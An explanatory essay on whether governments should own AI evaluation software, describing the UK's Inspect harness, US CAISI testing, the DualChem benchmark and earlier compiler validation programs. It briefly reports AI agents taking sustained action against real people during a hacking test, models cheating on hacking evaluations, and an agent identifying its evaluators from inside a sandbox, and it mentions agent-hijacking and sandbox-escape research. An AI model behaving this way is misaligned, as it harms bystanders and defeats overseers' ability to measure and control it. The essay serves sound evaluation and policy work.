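# Should governments build and maintain their own AI evaluation software?

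## What is AI evaluation software, and what would it mean for a state to own it?

An evaluation harness is software that gives tasks to an AI model, carries out the actions the model chooses, scores the results and keeps a log. Developers use harnesses to measure their models before release, researchers use them to compare models, and governments use them to test what new models can do, especially in fields such as hacking and biology, where a capable model could help someone cause serious harm. Some governments now write this software themselves. In May 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) released Inspect, a harness that anyone can use for free. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) describes it as the first AI safety testing platform from a state-backed body to go into wider use.

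Since the 1970s, states have tested software such as compilers (which turn source code into machine instructions), secure operating systems, cryptographic products and health records systems. Some of these testing programs still run and others have closed. Their record can help decide whether a state should build and maintain AI evaluation software, but only if we know what that software does and which parts of it a state could own.

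### One test from start to finish

A common test of hacking skill is the capture-the-flag exercise. A secret string, called the flag, is stored on a computer with a security flaw, and a player who exploits the flaw can read the string. AISI's *Tutorial* for Inspect sets up a simplified version for AI models in under thirty lines of code.

The harness starts with a test item made up of an instruction to find the flag, the files the model will need to examine, and the correct flag, which serves as the answer key. It sends the instruction to the model and then runs a loop. The model reasons about what to do and calls a tool, in this case the Linux command line or the programming language Python. The harness runs the command and returns the output to the model, and the loop repeats. A model might list the files, find a program that accepts input of any length, write a script that exploits the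 weakness, and submit the string that comes back. The harness also limits each attempt, to three submissions and thirty messages in AISI's example.

Every command runs inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that keeps the model's code away from other systems. Weak isolation can harm people who are not involved in the test. In August 2026 AISI reported that it had given AI agents (models that act through tools over many steps) internet access for a hacking evaluation, and that they had used it to take sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute responded by pausing its riskiest hacking tests, tightening internet access, starting to monitor tests as they run and reassessing their design. It resumed most evaluations around the start of October.

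When the model submits an answer, a scorer compares it with the answer key. Here the scorer only checks whether the submission contains the flag. Good advice on storing passwords has no single correct wording, so for questions like that the harness uses an AI model to grade the answer against a reference. By default, Inspect uses the model under test as the grader. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union, recommends checking such grades against human judgements on a sample of answers.

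The log holds the model's inputs and outputs and its exchanges with the sandbox. The same guide tells evaluators to keep it in full, together with the model version, the company that served the model, the exact version of the test code and all settings. The log can show a great deal that a total score does not. For example, the model may have misread the instructions, refused the task, or found a solution file that someone left in the sandbox. It may also have written that it seemed to be in a test, a sign of evaluation awareness, which can change how a model behaves.

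The statistical summary comes last. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 such tasks. Its score is 40%, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 30% to 50%. A second model that solved 46 might be no better. That interval treats the 100 tasks as a sample from a larger population of similar tasks. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy across that population from accuracy on the fixed items alone, because the two can differ and need different calculations. Using results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks (fixed collections of test items), NIST found that statistical models of the scores often measure the uncertainty more precisely than the usual methods.

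One engineer with a laptop could run this test, but testing many advanced models requires much more infrastructure. AISI divides its own system into five layers. Two are the harness and the sandboxes. A third sits between researchers and the companies that serve the models, and it audits calls and controls spending. The other two are the platform researchers work on and the supercomputing capacity to host the largest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. According to AISI, most of this infrastructure is undocumented, and every team that attempts serious evaluation builds it from scratch.

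### How the harness changes the score

The same model can earn very different scores on the same tasks, depending on how many tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) the harness lets it use. In mid-2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported this effect using 80% time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, at which the model has an 80% chance of success. On AISI's short hacking tasks, one recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes when allowed 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 4 hours when allowed 50 million.

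Tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens, so a tight token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and they count as failures. The budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. For models from the previous year, AISI's fitted trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

Larger compute budgets raise scores much more on some benchmarks than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks outside hacking, using both the usual budgets and much larger ones. With the larger budgets, average scores rose by nearly 12 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions across many subjects, and by about the same on FrontierMath, though the gains varied widely between models and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The gains were about 1 point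 or less on two software engineering benchmarks and one medical benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 9 points when the harness only acknowledged each answer and 25 points when it revealed whether the answer was correct.

Thorough testing costs a manageable amount per attempt. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $5,000 per model. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

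Settings other than the token budget also affect scores. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two versions of a harness that managed the model's working memory differently. One supplied the whole conversation so far, while the other shortened old tool results as space ran out and intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled. The model completely solved 43 of 169 programming tasks with the first version and 72 with the second. The memory window was very small, which makes managing it well unusually valuable. Hardware matters too. Anthropic, an AI developer, found a 6-point gap on one benchmark between the setups with the least and the most computing resources.

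Some evidence points to smaller effects. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, which ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks, changing the harness changed a model's pass rate by at most 8 points, and nearly all of the differences could have been due to chance. However, the number of tokens used per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites comparisons in which the same model's scores differed by 5 to 27 points between harnesses, but cautions that a score can also change when the same harness is run again. Without such reruns, a comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from the harness. The paper also cites a harness that scored 19% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73% with a full one.

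The size of the effect therefore depends on the task, the model and the setting, and a score measures a model together with its harness and budget. A government that receives only a developer's score cannot tell how much of it came from the settings. To check, it needs the settings and a way to rerun the test, both of which it could get without owning the harness.

### Six jobs and four ways to get a tool

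"Government evaluation" runs together six jobs that different organisations can do.

Somebody has to write the standard, which sets out what to test and how. NIST did this kind of work in January 2026, when it published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance for technical staff at AI developers, outside evaluators and companies that deploy AI. Building a test tool, such as Inspect, is a software engineering job. Holding the test items is a third job. A model trained on the questions or answers can score well without having the skill, a problem known as contamination, so an evaluator may keep sequestered data, which are test items it never shows to developers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US program that relies on such blind test data.

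Most people have in mind the job of running the test. NIST records that its AI testing centre, CAISI (CAISSI since autumn 2026), evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. A state can also leave testing to private laboratories and only accredit them, which means formally recognising that they are competent to carry out specified tests. The US government already does this for cryptographic products.

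Finally, somebody must decide what to do about a result, such as whether an agency buys the model, a regulator delays its release, or the developer has to add safeguards. The tester does not need that power. For example, CAISI has an agreement to support evaluation for the General Services Administration, which handles much of the US government's purchasing, so CAISI's tests inform another body's purchases.

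A state can take on some of these jobs and leave the rest to others. It could run its own secret test items on a private company's harness, or maintain a public harness and let accredited laboratories operate it. A state can build the tool with its own staff, or commission it from a contractor under a contract that settles who controls the source code. It can also buy a licence to a commercial product and depend on the vendor for changes, or adopt an open-source tool, which its staff may inspect and alter but which other people maintain. The adopted tool may be one that another state built. AISI, which built Inspect, reports that other government institutions use it.

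Legal ownership of an open-source tool means less than it seems to, since anyone may copy the code. The state keeps control over the official version and a staff who understand it well enough to change it. It also takes on the work of updating the tool when model providers change their interfaces, new kinds of agent appear, or sandboxes turn out to have security flaws.

### Testing with and without a specification

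The older public programs mostly did conformance testing, which checks whether a product does what a written standard requires. An encryption standard, for instance, fixes the exact output for every key and input. A tester gives the product inputs with known outputs and counts any mismatch as an error. If the product passes, a public body may issue a validation, which formally confirms that the product met the standard. No finite set of inputs can prove a product correct, but the tester and the manufacturer can both look up the right answer in the standard.

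Most AI evaluations have no such document. They measure a capability, such as skill at finding security flaws, or a tendency, such as how often a model deceives its user, and no specification states how much of either a model should have. The evaluator must first define the capability or tendency. CAISI staff members Keller, Steed and Bergman wrote in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that many current evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured". Their example is a claim about mathematical reasoning that rests only on accuracy at answering maths problems. In its guide, the International Network asks evaluators to define the "measurement construct", the concept they intend to measure, before they run anything.

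The lack of a specification also changes what a result means. A failed encryption test shows an error in the product, but a score of 40% on hacking tasks is neither a pass nor a fail until someone chooses a threshold, and a low score may only mean that the harness stopped the model too early. An AI evaluator therefore uses more judgement than a conformance tester did in choosing the tasks, the budget and the threshold. This creates more opportunity for capture, in which a public body comes to serve the interests of those it tests or of another party with a stake in the result.

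### The arguments for and against public ownership

Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at Anthropic, made the early case for public capacity in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They argued that AI kept surprising governments because officials lacked timely and detailed information about it, and that states should continuously measure the capabilities and effects of AI systems. They expected in-house work to tie the measurements to actual policy decisions, train public servants who could advise other departments, and produce infrastructure that a government could reuse without depending on outsiders. If governments held back, private interests would probably fund measurement schemes to suit themselves, and industry might capture the standards and "mark their own work". Universities and companies could still take on parts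 of the work, so long as government set the objectives and kept the core infrastructure. Whittlestone and Clark also warned that a measurement body could fail if it had no connection to the officials who make decisions. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues more urgently that governments must track capabilities in order to know when to restrain AI development, because otherwise a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. However, it demands at minimum only mandatory reporting by developers, which does not require state-owned evaluation software.

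One argument against state-built evaluation software is that procurement is slow. A government department usually has to write requirements, invite bids and pass security reviews before it can buy software or computing time, and by then developers may have replaced the models it meant to test. New tests can become outdated just as fast. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest cyber range AISI had built, a simulated network for practising attacks. Engineers who can build harnesses and sandboxes are also scarce and can earn far more at AI companies, and a small public team that loses a few of them may be unable to keep its software working. A government that builds its own harness may also spend tax money on something companies or universities already supply. VIPS, in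 a guide for engineers, lists DeepEval, the academic lm-evaluation-harness and the commercial platform Braintrust as alternatives to Inspect. State-built software also fits poorly with what NIST describes as the United States' "private sector-led approach" to standards. On this view, a state should say what it needs to know, buy or adopt the tools, and have its few experts interpret the results.

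## What AI evaluation tools have governments built so far?

Several governments have now built or commissioned evaluation tools, which gives some evidence on whether public software goes out of date as quickly as critics expect. The UK has gone furthest, with AISI staff writing Inspect, which companies, nonprofits and other governments now use to run tests. The US testing centre, CAISI, focuses more on running tests and writing guidance, and gets some of its software and test items from partners. Singapore, Japan and the European Union each use a different mix of these approaches.

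### How Inspect works and who uses it

J.J. Allaire led the development of Inspect as a staff engineer at AISI, after working on RStudio, a popular program for statistical computing. Allaire explained in *Case Study* (2024) that the institute made the code open source to build trust and let outsiders check and improve its methods. Inspect's MIT licence allows anyone to use, change or resell the software.

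An evaluation in Inspect has three parts: a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The front page of AISI's documentation, *Inspect*, illustrates them with a test of whether a model can follow what different people know. The dataset is a table of questions and answers. In one item, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, and the model must say where she will look for it. The solver controls how the model works on each question, in this case by prompting it to reason step by step, collecting an answer, and then having it criticise its own work. In this test, the scorer is a model that judges the final answer.

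Researchers can change one part without changing the others. They can give the same questions to a more elaborate solver, or switch to another company's model by changing a name in one command. This makes it easier to keep the harness the same when comparing models. Inspect can also give computing tasks to people, so evaluators can measure human performance on the same tasks they give models.

Other organisations can extend Inspect without changing its core code by writing packages that add connections to new models, new kinds of sandbox or new ways to read the logs. AISI's *Inspect Extensions* lists 26 such packages. AISI develops five of them, and Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that Allaire founded, develops nine. The other twelve come from research groups, companies and individual programmers.

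The strongest evidence of adoption comes from organisations that replaced their own software with Inspect or built on top of it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, tried Inspect for three months and then retired its in-house framework. AISI quotes Apollo as saying it switched because Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves". Apollo now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, has built its cloud platform, Hawk, around Inspect and contributes code to Inspect.

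Other governments also use Inspect, although AISI does not name them in that account. One is the United States, where, according to an AISI engineer, CAISI based its version of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, on a public version written for Inspect. In *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), AISI's director called the institute's tools the most widely used of any with government backing. AISI selected most of these testimonials, so they do not show how many organisations tried Inspect and stopped using it.

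### Keeping the ready-made evaluations working

A harness also needs tests to run. In November 2024, AISI launched Inspect Evals, a library of ready-made evaluations, with the London nonprofit Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* described dozens of tests in subjects such as coding, mathematics and cybersecurity. The library had more than 70 evaluations by July 2025 and more than 200 by June 2026. Many are versions of benchmarks that universities and companies had already published.

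*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how published benchmarks are added to the library, based on eight months of maintaining it. Volunteers rewrote each benchmark for Inspect, working in groups that lasted five weeks, with one manager for every five to ten engineers. They then ran a leading model on some of the questions, compared its score with the original result, and investigated any difference of more than 5%. Such differences were fairly common, both because the original code had bugs and because benchmark authors often leave out settings such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

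Checking takes money as well as time. Contributors often tested only 10–20% of a benchmark, or spent no more than $100, so they could miss rare faults. When someone changed an evaluation, the maintainers had to repeat the manual checks.

The maintainers also had to decide how to compare models fairly. Prompts that help one model may not help another, and nobody can try every prompt on every model. Abbas and colleagues chose to give models no special help, but acknowledged that this could also favour some of them.

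Their advice on statistics shows why it helps to keep the result for every question. Suppose again that one model solves 40 of 100 tasks and another solves 46. If we treat the two scores as independent, the 6-point gap has a margin of error of about 14 points. Comparing the models task by task can reduce that margin. If both models solved the same 39 tasks, the first alone solved one more and the second alone solved seven more, the margin would fall to about 5 points. Most of the uncertainty in the first calculation came from some tasks being harder than others, which affects both models alike.

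By autumn 2025 the library needed more upkeep than AISI was paying for. Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, an appeal to donors, reported that Arcadia had asked AISI to raise its capacity from 1.5 full-time staff to 3. Capacity instead fell to 1.2 because of AISI's budget limits and a new requirement to cover value added tax. The contract for September to November was worth £53,000. Arcadia estimated that it had about two-thirds of the engineering hours it needed to answer most bug reports and proposed changes on time.

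This affected two governments, which relied on the library for part of their testing. Six AISI employees and two from CAISI sent Arcadia detailed feedback. The problems Arcadia collected included evaluations that crashed and others that failed silently, for example because someone had set up a tool badly. Users who did not trust an evaluation had to check it themselves, which duplicated work. An update to software from the company Hugging Face stopped some evaluations from running. Arcadia asked for $50,000 to keep the library fully staffed, and private donors supplied it.

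Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains the library and accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance, according to its *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). Anyone else can still report faults and upload logs that show them, or publish an evaluation in their own repository and list it in the library's register. The maintainers therefore have less outside code to review.

### Who maintains Inspect now?

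AISI still controls the official version of Inspect. AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), the entry for a September release in an index of Python software, lists the institute as the author and links to a code repository under a UK government account. AISI's website also hosts the documentation.

However, work on Inspect no longer happens only inside government. Allaire is now at Meridian Labs, and his account on PyPI, the main public index of Python software, lists Inspect alongside several of Meridian's packages. In May 2026 Anthropic gave Meridian its testing tool Petri so that it would be independent of any AI developer. Petri uses one model to play out scenarios with the model under test and another to judge the transcript. Anthropic described Inspect as one of the tools already at Meridian. AISI and Meridian therefore appear to share Inspect's upkeep, with AISI as the official owner.

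One benefit of owning Inspect is having staff who know the software well enough to change it. That benefit is weaker now that Inspect's creator works elsewhere. On the other hand, Meridian can take on work that a government department might not fund, and it can hire without going through the civil service.

Meridian Labs' work overlaps with AISI's. Meridian's *Transcript Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), the index entry for a tool called Inspect Scout, lists Meridian as the tool's author, but AISI describes Scout on its website as "our open-source transcript analysis tool".

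### The Engineering Playbook and the newer tools

In June 2026 AISI published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to its whole testing system, with links to the code that is public. The system has five layers: Evaluate (the harness), Isolate (the sandboxes), Connect (the link to model providers), Run (the researchers' platform) and Scale (the supercomputing). The sandboxes have stricter containment for riskier work.

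AISI wrote the Playbook for single researchers, who can adopt one component, and for organisations that want to copy the entire design, which it describes as "building their own AISI". Copying the design could save a government with no evaluation software a good deal of work, but it would still have to pay for computers, secure them and hire people to run them. AISI calls the Playbook a snapshot and has promised to keep it up to date.

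Much of the newer software helps people understand what agents did. An agent that uses millions of tokens on a task leaves a log too long for anyone to read closely, and the score alone can mislead. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Scout lets evaluators analyse large collections of transcripts. Transect, which AISI released in autumn 2026, helps them follow an agent's work, choose which parts to examine and check their interpretation against the transcript.

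Another new tool, optstop, is meant to reduce the cost of an evaluation by stopping where the estimate is already precise or stable enough and continuing where the results are still uncertain. ControlArena, from October 2025, is for experiments on how to monitor and restrain AI agents that might try to cause harm.

AISI has also tested its own defences. In March 2026 it released SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether an agent can break out of its sandbox. The next month it put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can learn this much about its surroundings may also work out that it is being tested.

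### CAISI and its access to unreleased models

The US Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute at NIST. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

CAISI's main asset is its access to AI companies' models. The institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, which CAISI later renegotiated. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced three more on 5 May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These five companies let the centre test models before release and study them afterwards. They often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, because refusals would hide what a model could do if someone got around them. The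 agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

This kind of access depends on agreements that developers choose to sign, so a government cannot get it by writing a better harness. According to a March presentation by NIST (2026), some of the agreements also provide for confidential sharing of results and waive the developers' terms of service so that staff can try to break the safeguards.

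By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but only a few are public. Since mid-2025, most of the model evaluations on NIST's public list have covered Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, including several from DeepSeek and two from Z.ai, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. In July 2026 CAISI and AISI also published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, which trailed the leading closed American models at hacking.

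CAISI has written some software of its own. One project tests agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or file that an AI agent will read. The staff built a copy of an office suite like Google Workspace and used AI models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. They described the first experiments in January 2025 and released improved code. A later system searches for attacks automatically by creating them, keeping the more successful ones and varying those. CAISI then measures how much searching it takes to defeat each model. NIST found that ordinary security benchmarks often make models look safer than they are against attackers who adapt.

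CAISI draws on other agencies' expertise through a taskforce it chairs, whose members include the National Security Agency and the energy, homeland security and defence departments. Its research agreements with outside organisations such as METR, RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio give it access to private benchmarks, and it can share the improvements it makes to them.

Written guidance is another large part of CAISI's output. Its January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks was open for comment until the end of March. CAISI has also published on statistical methods and on monitoring AI systems after release. A newer draft covers how to measure uplift, the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task, and is open for comment until February 2027. This guidance can improve tests on any harness, so CAISI can affect how others evaluate models without maintaining the software they use.

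### DualChem: commissioning a test instead of building one

In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds testing tools for governments and businesses, published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it developed with the US centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry as the subject and contributed its knowledge of the risks. Scale had experts write 600 questions and evaluators with doctorate-level training review them. It also tested about 30 leading models on the questions.

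The questions are about ordinary chemistry that someone could also misuse, such as how to synthesise a substance, whereas earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests. On average, models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Scale also found that the models' judgements of risk differed greatly from those of experts. Models usually answered a question even when they identified that it might have a harmful use. The researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

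Commissioning brought in chemists and question writers whom a small government team would struggle to recruit. It was not especially fast, though, as the first benchmark appeared about 20 months after the partnership began in February 2025. Several generations of models came out in that time, although chemistry questions may stay useful for longer than tests of software skills.

The government worked with Scale on DualChem under a research and development agreement, which lets a US agency contribute staff and facilities to a partner but not money. An agency that pays for a test can specify in the contract who will own and update it. Here the government relied more on Scale's willingness to cooperate. Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company could build similar tests in any other field the government cares about.

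DualChem is a set of test items without a harness, so a government could use it alongside Inspect. Fenkell stressed that the data are held out to prevent contamination. For a public body, control over who sees such questions may matter more than who wrote them. Scale believes that government should interpret the results and make the policy decisions.

### Tools in Singapore, Japan and the EU, and NIST's Dioptra

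Singapore's media and technology regulator launched AI Verify in 2022, before the recent wave of AI safety institutes, to help companies test their own systems against a set of governance principles. The software tests fairness, robustness and explainability, mostly in conventional machine-learning models, and a checklist covers the company's procedures. In 2023 Singapore released the code and created the AI Verify Foundation to maintain it, with members such as Google, IBM and Microsoft.

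AI Verify was a poor fit for chatbots, which can produce almost any text, so in 2024 Singapore released Project Moonshot, which runs benchmarks on language models and helps people attack them with adversarial prompts. Both tools are mainly for companies that build or deploy AI products, whereas Inspect was built because a government needed to test the most advanced models itself.

Japan's AI Safety Institute, founded in 2024, published a guide to evaluating ten aspects of AI safety, including privacy, fairness and the control of harmful output. In 2025 it released an open-source tool that helps organisations apply the guide.

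Another NIST tool, Dioptra, comes from a different part of the agency than CAISI. Dioptra measures how attacks affect a machine-learning model. An attacker might corrupt the training data, for example, or alter an image so slightly that a person would not notice but a classifier would mislabel it. Users choose a model, an attack and a defence, and Dioptra records the experiment so that others can repeat it. NIST released version 1.0 in July 2024.

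The EU has relied more on contractors. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do it. In 2025 its AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of technical help, in six lots. Five covered risks including chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control over AI. The sixth was for software the office could use to evaluate AI agents. The EU's ability to change the tests and software it is commissioning will depend on the contract terms for code, data and support.

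### Budgets and staff

The UK has spent far more on AI evaluation than most countries. In 2023 it gave the taskforce that became AISI an initial £100 million. For fiscal year 2024, the US Congress provided up to $10 million for the institute that became CAISI. These were founding budgets for bodies with different jobs, but the difference in funding helps explain why the UK built a full testing platform while the US centre relied on partners.

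The UK's funding paid for technical staff. When Inspect came out in May 2024, AISI's *Fourth progress report* put the technical team at just over 30 researchers. AISI now has more than 100 technical staff, with experience from industry, universities and nonprofits, and by the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 advanced models. Only some of these staff work on shared software, and the trouble at Inspect Evals shows that a well-funded institute can still underfund maintenance. The £53,000 contract was tiny compared with AISI's founding budget, yet it supported a library that AISI's researchers used in their daily work.

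### Do the public tools stay current?

The table compares three tools from the Inspect family with DualChem. The contributor figure for Inspect includes AISI's own staff.

| Tool | Maintainer or publisher | Releases | Who contributes | Known users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | AISI, with Meridian Labs | 249 from April 2024 to late September 2026 | More than 240 people | AISI, Apollo Research, METR, CAISI |
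| Inspect Evals | Generality Labs | Version 0.30.0 in November 2026 | Approved contributors; others can list their own evaluations | AISI, CAISI, METR, RAND |
| Inspect Scout | Meridian Labs | 43 from September 2025 to mid-May 2026 | Open to outside developers | AISI |
| DualChem | Scale AI | First published October 2026 | Experts chosen by Scale | CAISSI |

Inspect has changed very quickly for government software. AISI published 55 versions in the last nine months of 2024, 101 in 2025 and 93 in the first nine months of 2026, when it averaged about one every three days. The November edition of Inspect Evals requires a version of Inspect at least 14 numbers later than the last of these, so the pace has continued. On this evidence, a state can keep a harness up to date for at least two and a half years if it makes the code open and lets engineers release changes without waiting for formal approval.

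Frequent releases can also change how an old evaluation behaves, and AISI still labels Inspect a beta, meaning that users should expect further changes. Abbas and colleagues warn that in a large shared library, an error in one popular version of a test could spread to everyone who uses it, and that relying on a single collection could lead evaluators to all overlook the same abilities.

Frequent updates to evaluation software also do not guarantee that its tests are hard enough for new models. AISI was updating Inspect every few days, but OpenAI's newest models still beat AISI's hardest cyber range. Engineers can add support for a new model in an afternoon, but designing a realistic network for it to attack can take months.

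The number of contributors is also a poor guide to how secure the work's funding is. In *3 months full-time contributing software to Inspect*, Duong reported 28 accepted changes to Inspect and another 28 to related projects over seven months. Meridian Labs based two of its packages on the results. A private donor gave $20,000 towards the work, and Duong did five months of it unpaid while looking for longer-term funding.

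## Why did governments stop maintaining their software test suites?

Inspect has stayed current for two and a half years. The US government maintained test suites for compilers and databases for much longer, then gave most of them up within about two years. The Defense Department commissioned the Ada language for the computers inside weapons and aircraft, and the first certificates for Ada compilers date from 1985. By the early 1990s NIST was publishing a quarterly list of products that had passed official tests for six programming languages, databases, graphics, networking, operating systems and cryptography. Between late 1996 and the end of 1998, NIST closed its language, database and operating system services, and the Defense Department closed its Ada office.

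### How a product earned its certificate

In the 1980s a program written for one company's compiler often failed on another's. According to Shape of Code's *Compiler validation used to be a big thing*, many vendors left out parts of a language standard or implemented them differently, so an agency that had built its software on one product could find it expensive to switch. The government responded by adopting industry standards as Federal Information Processing Standards and telling agencies to buy products that conformed. These standards covered COBOL, widely used in business; Fortran, widely used in scientific computing; SQL, the language for querying databases; and POSIX, which lets the same program run on different Unix-like operating systems.

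A vendor that wanted federal business could buy the COBOL, Fortran or Ada tests on tape, run them privately and fix whatever failed. It then paid for an official run, which a tester came to watch. The tester reported every failure, and NIST issued a certificate if the results justified one and put the product on its list. Procurement rules gave vendors a reason to do this. According to *Validated Products List* (Kailey, 1993), an agency could reject a bid that included an unvalidated compiler, or declare a vendor in default for failing to deliver a validated one.

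Certificates expired, and a compiler stayed on the list only if it had undergone official testing in the previous twelve months. NIST could waive the retest only if the last run had found no errors, the vendor certified in writing that the compiler had not changed, and no new version of the test suite had come out.

A listed product did not always conform to the standard. Vendors could sell a COBOL compiler with known faults if they corrected the faults within a year, and in January 1993 several COBOL compilers from Amdahl, Bull and Hewlett-Packard had faults on record. Ada compilers, by contrast, had to pass every test that applied to them. NIST also relied on vendors' word for some computers that had not been tested. Digital Equipment Corporation ran the COBOL tests on one model of its VAX computer and certified that the compiler would give the same results on dozens of others.

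NIST required every relational database the federal government bought to conform to the SQL standard, and it wrote the SQL tests itself. For Pascal, however, the British Standards Institution supplied the tests, and a Californian company, Perennial, sold the ones for C. The government could therefore run an official program using a test suite it did not own.

### One Ada validation from start to finish

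The Ada Validation Facility's *Ada Compiler Validation Summary Report* (1989) describes how a team tested a compiler from Verdix Corporation in February 1989. The team used version 1.10 of the Ada Compiler Validation Capability (ACVC), a suite of 3,717 tests in six classes. The compiler ran on a Hewlett-Packard computer and produced code for a separate circuit board with no operating system, an arrangement common in embedded equipment.

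| Class | What the compiler had to do | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| A | Accept legal programs, such as ones that use another language's reserved words as ordinary names | 130 |
| B | Find every error in illegal programs | 1,140 |
| C | Correctly compile legal programs that check their own results as they run | 2,350 |
| D | Cope with large programs, such as ones with deeply nested loops | 17 |
| E | Handle options and ambiguities in the standard in a permitted way | 34 |
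| L | Refuse to run faulty programs made of separately compiled parts | 46 |

Verdix first submitted its own results, and the facility found that the compiler had passed every applicable test. The team then took the tests on magnetic tape to Aloha, Oregon, reviewed the scripts Verdix had written to run them, ran the tests and archived the output.

The organisers had already withdrawn 36 tests because they were wrong. Another 329 did not apply to this compiler, mostly because they needed more precise floating-point numbers than it supported, a limit the Ada standard allowed. The compiler passed the remaining 3,352. The team had to split ten of the class B tests into smaller programs because one syntax error kept the compiler from detecting later ones.

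The suite also had a small equivalent of an evaluation harness, a shared package called REPORT. It recorded whether each test passed and contained functions that stopped the compiler from optimising away the operation under test. The team checked this package first and would not have attempted the validation if it had been faulty.

Finally, a Verdix vice-president signed a declaration that the company had made no deliberate extensions to the language. Tests could not establish that, since nobody can write a test for every feature a vendor might have added. The officials who signed the report did not promise that the compiler was free of other faults, and they limited the result to the compiler version and computers listed in the report.

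### Keeping the Ada suite current

The Ada program also set expiry dates for its tests. These mattered most when Ada 95, a major revision, replaced the 1983 language. According to Ada Home's *Ada Compiler Validation Capability (ACVC)*, from January 1995 vendors could use either version 1.11 of the suite, for the old language, or version 2.0, which combined older tests with new ones. Both versions expired in March 1997, and certificates based on them expired a year later. Vendors then had to use version 2.1, which added 376 tests.

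Because certificates expired on a fixed date, vendors that tested early had theirs for longer. Intermetrics validated a compiler for a Raytheon weapons control computer in October 1995, and its certificate lasted almost two and a half years, until 31 March 1998. A company that waited until early 1997 would have had little more than a year. All vendors had to move to the new tests at about the same time.

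Revising the suite was hard work even though a written standard defined the right answers. The Ada Validation Facility's *Ada Compiler Validation Summary Report* (1995) on the Intermetrics compiler lists 313 withdrawn tests. Many treated things that Ada 95 now allowed as errors. Others contained ordinary mistakes. One used the wrong variable name, one swapped two letters in a string it was checking, and one looped forever. The rules also gave vendors time to catch up with the language. To be validated under version 2.0, a compiler only had to pass the tests carried over from the old suite, and a page attached to the certificate showed its results on the rest.

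### What did a certificate prove?

Customers and vendors disagreed about this. In an online discussion, *Re: Ada Core Technologies and Ada95 Standards* (1996), John McCabe, who wrote control software for satellite instruments, complained that validation of the old language "didn't appear to prove much". He had found a disturbing number of basic faults in his own validated compiler. He argued that a user who pays $40,000 for a development kit should be able to expect it to work, and that he could not wait for faults to show up in a $250 million satellite.

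Robert Dewar, whose company Ada Core Technologies made the compiler GNAT, replied that McCabe was asking for something no test suite could provide. A suite could test loops nested to every depth from 1 to 1,000, and the compiler could still fail at 1,001. In Dewar's view, validation showed that a vendor had implemented the language without significant gaps and had got the tested parts right, but it did not assess speed or ease of use. If he had to choose, he would trust a compiler's record with thousands of real users more than validation. But validation under version 2.0 had also found problems in GNAT that all those users had missed.

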